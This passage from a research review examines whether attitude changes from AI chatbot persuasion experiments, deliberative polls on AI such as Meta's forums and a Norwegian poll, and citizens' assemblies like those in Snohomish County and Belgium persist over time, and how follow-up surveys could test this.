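In nearly all of these experiments, researchers asked people to discuss a subject that the chatbot had been instructed to argue about, whereas in ordinary use people choose the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

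The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also measured the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month. The covert arguments changed that share by 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

Neither effect was measured again later. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small. The 21-point figure therefore comes from what people said immediately after the conversation. If the open conversation kept 36% to 42% of its effect for a month, as in the British experiment, about 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations would remain. That would still be around four times the covert effect at the end of the eight weeks.

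Weekly surveys found no sign that the covert effect built up over weeks of repetition, which could have offset fading. Four in ten users in that group never saw the chatbot mention a basic income. The rest saw only brief mentions, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Any effect may have faded within days. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among users who had discussed a suitable subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.06 among those who had done so in the week before it, and 0.03 among all users. Rapid fading would produce this pattern, but users chose when to discuss these subjects, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

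A pilot on the same service better shows how the effect faded. For about a week in July 2026, researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. They then asked participants the same five questions for about nine weeks. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much further the one-sided chatbot moved people toward its position than the balanced one did.

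| Time after the first survey | All five questions | "Scientists agree that social media is harmful" | Banning social media for under-16s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 3 weeks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5 weeks | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 8 weeks | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| About 9 weeks | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Across all five questions, 58% of the effect remained after three weeks and 16% after about nine. The margins of error are wide, so changes from one survey to the next mean little, but the overall decline was statistically significant. The effect on the belief about scientists was the most durable, remaining statistically significant for eight weeks. Support for a ban never changed detectably. Messages about automation produced a similar split between beliefs and policy preferences. Velez and colleagues did not preregister the pilot.

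### Are conspiracy theories a good guide to views on AI policy?

A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, so a fact can undermine it. Someone who believes that the US government staged the September 11 attacks, on the grounds that jet fuel cannot melt steel, may change their mind on learning that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. That fact will still be true in two months, and they are unlikely to hear a good answer to it. A person who comes to support licensing AI models will soon hear reasonable arguments against it, such as its cost or its effect on competition. Their view also depends on how they weigh safety against those drawbacks, which no fact can settle.

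The 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories also began with people who already believed one and could explain why, so the chatbot had a specific piece of evidence to address. Many people have no comparable reason for their opinion on AI policy. A chatbot would have no main reason to refute when talking to them, though the conversation might give them their first real opinion.

The voters in Miami drew on memories of how others had treated them, and they kept those memories after the canvasser left. Few people have an experience that bears as directly on whether governments should test AI models before release, which is another reason that prejudice may be a poor guide to attitudes toward AI.

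Conversations can also create false beliefs, and later corrections can remove them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Several leading models increased belief substantially when told to argue for the theory, and the study found no consistent evidence that arguing against it worked better on average. A later correction reversed the effect among people who had come to believe a theory more strongly.

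Someone who seems convinced at first may still abandon a belief after one correction. If nobody challenges the belief, it might last for months, so a follow-up survey can find high retention even when an opinion would not survive an opposing argument. This matters for policy attitudes too, because some of the claims that persuade people in conversations are false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An attitude that depends on inaccurate claims could fade when people learn the truth, or it could outlast the correction if they have since found other reasons for it.

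Velez and colleagues' experiment comes closest to AI policy because it tested covert arguments about a basic income, which people often propose as a response to jobs lost to AI. Eight weeks of these arguments changed answers to seven questions about AI itself by 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The retention figures for conversations come from elections, kidney sales, social media, moral judgments and a broad mix of British policy issues, so applying them to AI risk or regulation is an inference.

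If a conversation about AI regulation had the same effect as those on British policy, it would shift support by about 9 points at first, and a little over 3 points would remain after a month. Under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size example, a follow-up would need about 900 people per group to detect a 3.3-point effect, or about 320 if it adjusted for people's earlier answers. A follow-up of a written message about regulation would need far more people, so it would cost less to start with conversations.

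## What happens to opinions about AI in a deliberative poll?

People who take part in a deliberative poll about AI usually finish it knowing more about AI and viewing it somewhat more favorably. Deliberation changes their views on particular rules less than the before-and-after figures suggest, because people who only answer the surveys change their answers too. Most of the evidence comes from six polls held since 2022. The published results stop at the end of each event, so they cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

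### One weekend, step by step

The largest of the six took place on October 28 and 29, 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, wanted to know what principles should guide chatbots' dealings with users. It organized a Community Forum in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioral Insights Team, a consultancy. The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its online panels, which anyone can join (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

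| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 16,344 |
| Said they were interested in taking part | 5,476 |
| Received an invitation to deliberate | 3,974 |
| Took part | 1,545 |
| Joined the control group instead | 1,502 |
| Controls who answered the second survey | 1,108 |

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same event, reports that the organizers randomly assigned the interested people to the two groups. The deliberating group received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals, such as letting chatbots use a person's past conversations. They then met by video, typically in groups of 5 to 12. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, limiting each turn to 45 seconds, prompting people who had not spoken and stepping in when someone was uncivil. Each video group also wrote questions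 for the expert panels.

In all four countries, more people said afterward that AI had a positive impact.

| Share who said so | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (%) | 77.6 | 56.4 | 65.8 | 49.8 |
| After (%) | 81.7 | 61.0 | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Change (points) | +4.1 | +4.6 | +8.8 | +4.6 |

All four increases were statistically significant, but Chang and colleagues do not report how the controls answered this question, so we cannot tell how much of the change would have happened anyway. Some of it may also have come from trying a chatbot rather than from discussion. The share of American participants who had ever used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose from 59.5% to 71.3% between the two surveys, and it rose in the other countries too. British adults whom researchers encouraged to use ChatGPT for office tasks became more positive about AI without any deliberation.

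### What remains after subtracting the controls' change

Chang and colleagues publish differences-in-differences for 36 of the proposals, which people rated from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about 7. The American result is the weakest, since 36 independent tests would yield four or more false positives about 10% of the time.

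In the United States, participants' ratings changed significantly on 16 proposals, but on only four did the change differ significantly from the control group's. Deliberation could still have caused part of the other 12 changes, because comparing two groups adds sampling error. Some changes clearly owed little to the weekend. In Germany, for example, participants' support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user fell by 0.69 points, but it also fell by 0.50 among the controls, who had read and discussed nothing.

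The table shows five of the proposals, with effects in points net of the controls. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
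| Use a person's emotional cues to offer support, if the user is informed | −0.01 | +0.62* | +0.61* | +0.15 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| Help with human relationships without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

The first two rows show the forum's most convincing result. In every country, support fell for chatbots that use past conversations without telling people, and rose for chatbots that do so openly and let people delete the record. Germany's effects were not significant, but they were in the same direction, and a pattern this consistent across four separate samples is unlikely to be due to chance. The countries diverged on other proposals, and support for secret help with relationships moved in opposite directions in Brazil and Germany.

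The German figures need particular caution. Before the event, German participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. Five of the eight significant German effects involve those 13 proposals, and all five are in the direction that would close the initial gap. Groups that initially differ by chance tend to give more similar answers when surveyed again, even without deliberation.

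The largest German effect, +1.01 points, was for chatbots that draw mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants raised their ratings by 0.48 points and the controls lowered theirs by 0.53, so more than half of the gap between the groups came from people who had not deliberated. German participants became slightly less supportive of secret help with relationships, from 3.16 to 3.04, and the effect is positive only because the controls' support fell further.

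### A larger shift in Norway

A smaller Norwegian poll produced bigger changes. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) asked people whether public bodies should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, whom to release on parole, and which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. They held the poll on two days in June and September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly) and come from the article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024).

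| Use of AI | Participants before | Participants after | Controls before | Controls after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 | +0.88 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 | +0.80 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 | +0.97 |

All three effects were statistically significant, with margins of error of about half a point. On parole, the average participant went from mild opposition to mild support. The three effects covered 13% to 16% of the scale's range, more than the largest effect in Meta's forum (11%).

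The timing may explain part of the difference. In 2022 few Norwegians had thought much about AI in government, so the briefing probably gave them many new considerations. The three uses were also concrete, and participants could hear what an algorithm would do in each case. But only 118 people deliberated and 89 served as controls, and small samples can produce large effects by chance.

Arnesen and colleagues link the increase in support to participants' greater knowledge of AI. Participants rated their own knowledge 0.38 points higher afterward on a five-point scale, net of the controls, but they did not take a test. The poll also combined information, discussion and contact with experts, so it cannot show which of these raised support.

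*Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page by fAIrgov, the research project behind the poll, reports that the Norwegian public's knowledge of AI has increased over the years and that support for its use has increased with it. A follow-up would therefore need to survey the control group again as well as the participants.

### Agents, glasses and a Colorado law

Meta's next forum, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 served as controls. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford center that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted agents to ask for consent and to be open about the tasks they complete. The share who saw AI's impact as positive rose by 8 to 12 points in four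 of the countries and only 1 point in South Africa.

In November 2025, six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) backed an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent needed a person's approval before the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that people in both countries wanted agents to suit their culture, but preferred being asked about it to having the agent guess from their location or language. Both accounts describe opinions after deliberation but give no before-and-after figures, so they don't show whether those opinions had changed.

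Meta also held a forum on AI glasses that month. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reported the results for the 319 American participants in June 2026. Opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically select what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7% to 80.4%, and support for having no rules in public places fell from 35.8% to 24.3%. A separate group of about 250 people deliberated in India, according to the lab's *AI Wearables*.

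These are some of the biggest shifts in any poll on AI, but the report does not subtract the control group's changes from them. Although the controls answered both surveys, the report uses their answers only to check that they resembled the participants before the deliberation. In 2023, few of the American controls' average ratings moved by more than 0.4 points. If they changed by similar amounts this time, that could not explain the 1.3-point rise in the rating for workplace and school rules, but it could explain smaller changes, such as a 0.3-point rise for letting people decide for themselves in public.

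The report also compares the forums over time. After deliberating, 54.4% of the Americans in the 2023 forum thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. In the 2025 forum, the share rose from 38.2% before deliberation to 47.2% after. (The report gives the fall from 54.4% to 47.2% as 9.7 points, but the difference is 7.2.) The people who deliberated in 2025 ended up less positive than the 2023 participants had been before deliberating. The two forums had different participants, so the fall does not mean that the 2023 participants changed back. But a company still relying on the 2023 figure in 2025 would have been using a result that the new poll did not reproduce.

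In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about the proposals in the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The control groups had 273 and 67 people, according to the lab's announcement, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which describes the design and topics but not the results. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* also lists polls on AI in schools and on information integrity in Taiwan.

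### More knowledge, more approval or a reshuffled group?

Participants learn about AI, but mostly what terms mean. In the forum on glasses, the share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a language model's "hallucinations" are rose from 38% to 55%. The share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who could say what kind of data language models use rose from 12% to 13%. If people change their minds without learning how the technology works, they may find it hard to defend their new opinion when someone later challenges it.

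Approval of AI can rise along with awareness of its faults. In 2023, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data grew by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, the same countries where more people came to see AI's impact as positive. Agreement that chatbots would make people less lonely also rose in all four countries, by between 0.1 and 10.6 points. A year later, support for a similar statement fell in five other countries, so deliberation does not make people accept every favorable claim about AI. None of these figures has a published comparison with a control group.

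Some apparent gains in support come from people who previously had no opinion. Helping them form one is a real effect of deliberation, but it is different from changing an existing opinion. One proposal in the forum on glasses was that the glasses should work out what to record but ask permission first. Support rose from 41.3% to 46.0%, but opposition also rose, from 29.4% to 32.9%, because the share without an answer fell by 10.5 points. The average rating barely moved (5.57 before and 5.61 after). In the 2023 forum, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and stayed at about 8% among controls.

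Goyal and colleagues looked for a kind of change that averages conceal, which they call opinion mixing. Suppose Ana supports a proposal more than Ben does. If both become two points more supportive, their order stays the same. If Ana develops doubts and Ben is won over, the order reverses, and the group's average may not change at all. Goyal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ:

τ = share of pairs in the same order before and after − share of pairs in reversed order

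A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, and a τ of 0 means that as many pairs reversed as kept their order. In the 2023 forum, the median τ across 44 questions was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls, and participants' τ was lower than controls' on 41 of the questions. In Meta's 2022 forum on safety in virtual worlds, it was lower on 69 of 71 questions.

The share of reversed pairs, (1 − τ) ÷ 2, is about 34% for participants and 31% for controls, so deliberation reordered about three more pairs in every hundred. The effect is very consistent but small. Controls, who only took the survey twice, reversed almost as many pairs as participants did.

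Goyal and colleagues interpret the extra mixing as a sign that people reconsidered their positions instead of drifting together. But some participants may have been tired after a long weekend and answered less carefully, which would also scramble the order. A third survey (T3) could help distinguish these explanations. If participants had settled on new positions, their order at T2 would predict their order at T3 better than their order at T1 would, but not if they had answered carelessly at T2.

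The same analysis can be used to estimate how stable the general public's answers are on single policy questions, which research on AI has rarely shown. Goyal and colleagues measured how far people with high ratings tended to lower them and people with low ratings to raise them. If the spread of answers stays the same, this measure equals √((1 − r) ÷ 2), where r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. The controls' median was 0.526, which gives r = 1 − 2 × 0.526², or about 0.45. Allowing for the slight narrowing in the spread of their answers raises r to about 0.49. That is far below the 0.80 found for German students on a 12-question scale of attitudes toward AI, and it suggests that many people had no firm view on these proposals when they began.

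Deliberation did not consistently increase or reduce disagreement. In 2023, participants' answers moved closer together on 40 of the 44 questions, but the control group's answers also did so on nearly all of them. In 2022, participants' answers moved further apart on 28 of 71 questions.

Goyal and colleagues studied why opinions move at a 2021 event where 617 people from US colleges and universities discussed political, economic and climate reforms, not AI. They had a language model rate 6,232 of the participants' statements. When a small group's statements were one point more supportive of a proposal (on a 0 to 2 scale), its members shifted about 1.6 points more in favor (on a 0 to 10 scale). The link was stronger when speakers backed their views with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no detectable difference. Members who said nothing about the proposal also shifted, by about 1.2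 points.

Nobody assigned these statements at random, so it is unclear whether they changed participants' opinions. Participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the group. But if hearing others does change opinions, a participant's final opinion depends partly on who else happened to be in the group, and that influence ends when the group breaks up.

### Who turns up, and who writes the briefing?

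Only a third of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum were interested in taking part, which limits how far the results apply to everyone else. This low interest cannot explain the differences between participants and controls, because both groups came from the interested third.

Turnout is a harder problem, because only 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed its second survey. A weekend of video calls takes far more effort than a questionnaire, so the control group includes many people who would have skipped the weekend. Those who attended may have been unusually curious or open to changing their minds, so the effect on them may be larger than on the public. Chang and colleagues point out that the two groups held similar opinions beforehand, which is true outside Germany. YouGov also weighted both groups to match the population in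 age, gender and education. Neither the similar opinions nor the weighting ensures that the groups were equally open to persuasion.

Organizers could deal with this simply by also surveying the invited people who did not attend. In Brazil, for example, they sent the second survey only to the controls and the attendees. Including the absentees would have let them compare everyone invited with everyone in the control group, as randomly assigned. The effect would look smaller, since it would include people who did not take part. In the United States, where 40.6% of those invited took part, a drop of 0.60 points among attendees would appear as a drop of about 0.24 points (0.60 × 0.406) if the absentees changed only as much as the controls. Dividing by the turnout rate would then recover the effect on those who attended.

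The Norwegian researchers recruited 207 people, fewer than 1% of a random population sample of 24,001. The recruits closely matched the population in gender, income and country of birth. But 61% had higher education, compared with 37% of the full sample, and 81% had voted in the last national election, compared with 69%. The effects were essentially identical after the researchers weighted the results by age, gender and county, but those weights did not correct for the imbalances in education and voting.

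Company sponsorship raises a different concern, because a sponsor can influence a poll by shaping the questions, without tampering with the answers. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum, and the 36 proposals on which the report compares participants with the controls all concern how chatbots should behave or how people may use them. None addresses whether a company should delay a product or pay for the harm it causes. If the agenda is narrow, people can deliberate carefully and still have no chance to express their main concern.

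The results have not always suited the sponsor, however. Participants turned against chatbots that use past conversations without telling people and against glasses that record without being prompted. After deliberating, only 24% wanted companies to decide how people use AI glasses in public, while 39% wanted governments to. The Research Council of Norway, a public body, paid for the Norwegian project, and support for AI still rose in its poll, so a favorable shift does not require corporate money. Meta's forums covered other countries and other questions, so the comparison cannot rule out that corporate money contributed to a favorable shift there.

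Briefing materials could influence results no matter who funds the forum. At Meta's 2023 forum and the Industry-Wide Forum, outside advisers checked the materials for balance, and some of the advisers also spoke as experts. This review keeps out obvious propaganda, but if the advisers share a blind spot, it can affect both the materials and the panels. In the forum on glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the discussion platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, although most thought it had tried to make sure they considered opposing arguments.

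The most direct test would be to randomly assign participants one of two briefings that advisers accept as balanced, one giving more space to benefits and the other to risks. If both groups ended up with the same opinions, the choice of materials would matter little. If not, the result would depend on an editorial decision, and people might change their minds again when they heard the arguments their briefing gave less space to.

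### Two surveys and no third

The lab surveyed participants in America in One Room again ten months later, but no comparable survey has appeared for the six polls on AI.

| Poll | Participants | Controls | Third survey (T3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2022 | 118 | 89 | None reported |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | 1,108 | None; controls answered only two surveys |
| Meta, 2024 | About 900 | About 1,000 | None reported |
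| Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | 254 | 340 | None announced |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 | Not stated | None announced |
| AI glasses (US), November 2025 | 319 | Not stated | None reported |

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that the Industry-Wide Forum aims to give companies "durable steers", but without follow-up the organizers can't tell whether participants' opinions last. The lab plans another forum for 2026, which will measure durability only if the organizers also question the 2025 participants again. The lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* quotes James Fishkin, its director, as saying that the 2023 forum revealed "the public's considered judgments". Chang and colleagues apply the term even to opinions that did not change, since people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. That is a good reason not to judge a poll by the size of its shifts, but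 people can still drop an opinion months after keeping it through a weekend of deliberation.

Most of these polls are too small for a follow-up to show reliably whether opinion changes lasted. In the American part of the 2023 forum, a remaining effect would have to be about 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 10 to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is as large as the biggest immediate effect there. For the poll on Colorado's law, the effect would have to be about 0.7 points in the national sample and 1.3 in the Colorado one. These estimates assume that answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, that first and later answers correlate at 0.5, and that everyone responds again.

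Combining the four countries in the 2023 forum would lower the detection threshold to about 0.3 points. Support for chatbots that use past conversations without telling people fell by an average of 0.67 points across those countries. A combined follow-up would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a drop half that size, or about 70% if 40% of each group had not responded.

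## What do citizens' assemblies on AI show, and do their conclusions reach the wider public?

Citizens' assemblies on AI show what small groups of residents can agree on after several days of learning and discussion. They provide little evidence on whether members keep their opinions, because organizers seldom publish what members thought at the start and no known survey has measured their attitudes months later. It is also unclear whether other people change their minds when they hear an assembly's conclusions.

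### What a recommendation measures

Unlike the results of a deliberative poll, an assembly's recommendations do not measure changes in opinion, because a proposal can pass without anyone changing their mind. In June 2026 an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, recommended that the county always tell residents when they are dealing with an AI communication system. A member, Hillary Moralez, had noticed during the discussions that "pretty much everybody hates AI calls", according to *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), a report by the public radio station KNKX. If most members arrived with that opinion, the assembly did not produce it, even though the opinion may well last for years.

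Members may also vote for proposals they don't much like. One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while other members wanted a limit closer to 5%. Someone who wanted 5% might still vote for 15% because it was better than no limit. If that person rejected the 15% limit in a later survey, their answer would look like reversion, though they had wanted a stricter rule all along.

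Members write the recommendations during the assembly, so organizers can't ask them about the exact wording at T1. They can ask only about AI in general or about policies they expect to come up.

### One vote short in Snohomish County

The Snohomish assembly advised the county council on how the government should use AI. Organizers mailed 15,000 letters to randomly selected addresses, then drew a representative group from those who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Each member received $500. Over three weekends in May and June, they questioned experts, studied the AI tools the county already used, and acted out scenes such as a 911 caller struggling with an automated operator.

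On the last day, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that members approved 35 of more than 50. They wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and a new board to oversee the county's AI systems.

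Accounts of the assembly differ on its size. The National Civic League, which supported the project, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40 members, while KNKX and Sanford give 29. The votes fit the lower figure. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or class of jobs, received 79%. A count of 23 votes out of 29 rounds to 79%, but no number of votes out of 40 does. Perhaps 40 people accepted places and 11 never came or dropped out. If some left because they disliked where the discussion was heading, the votes would overstate agreement in the original group.

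With 29 people voting, a proposal needed 24 votes to pass, and the one on jobs failed by a single vote. A recommendation that passed with exactly 24 votes would fail in a second vote if one supporter had doubts. If every member were 85% likely to support a proposal on any given day, it would fail about a quarter of the time, even if nobody's underlying attitude had changed. An assembly's recommendations are therefore easier to interpret if its report gives the exact vote on each one.

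Two members described opposite changes in their views. Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI altogether, but came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had wanted to help the county make the most of AI, said he now thought more about its social effects. Interviews cannot show how common either change was, and the reporters did not mention any survey of members before and after the assembly.

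An evaluation may provide more evidence. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, FIDE North America, which promotes citizens' assemblies, was to evaluate the process. It does not appear to have published its findings. The council recognized the assembly's work in July, according to HeraldNet's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026). In November, several months later, New America's event on the assembly listed Raithatha as a speaker alongside two councilmembers. However, members who agree to speak in public are probably among those who valued the assembly most.

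### Trust in AI rose sharply in Belgium

The clearest figures on members' attitudes come from a Belgian panel on how AI should develop in the European Union. The Belgian government convened it during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the EU, and 60 people met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April 2024. They produced nine key messages calling for AI that serves everyone's interests, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. Members approved all nine almost unanimously.

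A vote is a poor substitute for a survey. One member agreed with the message that humans should stay involved in decisions, but abstained because he felt he had had little chance to join the debate.

The organizers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. The table shows average agreement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), as reported in *A citizens' view of artificial intelligence within the EU* (Missions Publiques and partners, 2024).

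| Statement | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 | +1.2 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 | −0.7 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| AI will have a major impact on my professional life | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 | +0.1 |

The increase in trust is 30% of the scale's range, about twice the largest effect in the Norwegian deliberative poll. It is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error would be about 0.4 points even if individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Only three people dropped out, too few to account for the increase. If all 60 answered at the start and those three all gave the lowest possible rating, their departure would have raised the average by less than 0.1 points.

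But the panel had no control group, and part of the change may have come from the first day, when members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as health and job placement. These demonstrations might have raised trust even without three weekends of deliberation.

Some members may also have answered more positively to please the organizers. Their trust in the federal government barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0, and their trust in European institutions fell from 3.5 to 3.4, which suggests that they did not become more generous with every answer. They could still have felt pressure to be positive about AI in particular. Their confidence that citizens chosen by lottery can develop a vision on complex issues did rise, from 3.8 to 4.4.

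Members expected as much impact on their own work as before, but far fewer saw AI as a threat to employment. This suggests that they changed their minds about how AI will affect jobs, but not about how much. News of layoffs could reverse this belief about the future more easily than it could reverse a preference for human oversight. Missions Publiques and its partners call the panel "transformative", but the second survey was taken on the last day, so it cannot show whether the new views lasted through the summer.

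### Panels that stayed active, and panels that left only a report

The People's Panel on AI, which the British nonprofit Connected by Data coordinated in 2023, came closest to reconvening. In its fifth recommendation, the panel called for a continued national conversation on AI, including keeping the panel itself, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023). Two members spoke at a technology industry summit that December, and Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024) included a video of them and a briefing on what organizers had learned. The panel later contributed to a review of evidence on people's experiences of AI, according to the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions*.

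A panel that stays in touch is easy to survey again, but its members' continued involvement might be the reason their new attitudes last. Members who keep speaking about AI and advising researchers continue to hear arguments and repeat their own. Even if their new attitudes lasted a year, members of an assembly that disbanded could still have returned to their earlier views. A follow-up would need to record how active each person had remained.

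In 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered how AI decisions should be explained, and recorded their votes. The counts show how divided each jury was at the end, but only a later vote by the same jurors could show whether the division lasted.

In Norway, 26 people discussed their expectations of AI in public services for the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025). The Norwegian deliberative poll had covered a similar subject three years earlier. The workshop involved a different group and a different format, and it took place after ChatGPT had changed what people knew about AI. Any of these could explain a difference between the two groups' opinions, so the workshop can't be treated as a follow-up to the poll.

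Before a Swiss assembly met for four full days in 2025, the EPFL AI Center, at a technical university in Lausanne, surveyed people across French-speaking Switzerland about AI. The other assemblies had no such survey. Researchers could repeat it to see how public opinion changed after the assembly published its proposals, though other news about AI would also affect the answers.

### Do other people change their minds?

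An assembly might influence people outside it in two ways. Its report could give them arguments they had not considered, or they could trust its conclusions because ordinary people like themselves had studied the subject. The second is more like a party cue. Research on messages suggests the effects of new arguments may last longer than those of cues, so someone who reads the assembly's reasons might keep a new opinion longer than someone who sees only a headline about 35 recommendations.

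*Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2023) reviewed 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 on the "spillover effects" of mini-publics, a term it uses for both lasting effects on participants and effects on everyone else. Several findings were consistent enough to suggest that each kind of effect can occur, but there were so few studies that the evidence for most effects was tentative or mixed. A broader overview, *The Consequences of Deliberative Minipublics* (Jacquet and van der Does), found that most research from 1984 to 2018 took a narrow view of what mini-publics can change.

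Much of the research on people outside the assemblies measures their confidence in politics rather than their policy attitudes. In Oregon, panels of citizens study proposed laws before the public votes on them. *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* (Leighninger, 2026) describes a study that followed voters over time and found that those who knew of the panels' work changed their sense of whether they can influence politics (their political efficacy). A voter can gain that confidence without changing their mind about the law. Voters who pay attention to a panel may also differ from those who don't, so awareness of the panel may not have caused the whole change.

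Other studies have found that mini-publics can make political decisions seem more legitimate to people who did not take part, but many of these studies describe an ideal mini-public. Real ones have flaws that outsiders may hear about. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators kept cutting off discussion of AI's environmental impact. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject, which the facilitators agreed to add as an appendix. A resident who read about this dispute might trust the other recommendations less.

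People outside an assembly may also respond differently depending on who they are. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) note in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* that messages can be less persuasive when the audience doesn't share an identity with the source. A group chosen to resemble the population might have an advantage, since most people could find someone like themselves in it.

Even when the public later agrees with an assembly, the assembly may not be the reason. Voters in Fort Collins, Colorado, approved the recommendations of an assembly on a subject other than AI (Lukensmeyer, 2026), but they might have done so even if the assembly had never met.

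An assembly can persuade the wider public only if people hear about it. The Belgian organizers invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came. The British panel also failed to get the mainstream coverage it had aimed for, according to Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024). The Snohomish assembly had more success with local media, partly because reporting by KNKX and Cascade PBS had helped prompt it.

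Low awareness shrinks any effect on public opinion. If an assembly's conclusions raised support for a rule by 5 points on a 100-point scale among people who read them, but only one resident in ten did, the public average would rise by 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that change would take about 39,000 people in each of two surveys. If half of the effect faded, detecting what remained would take about 157,000 people in each.

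### A follow-up that organizers could afford

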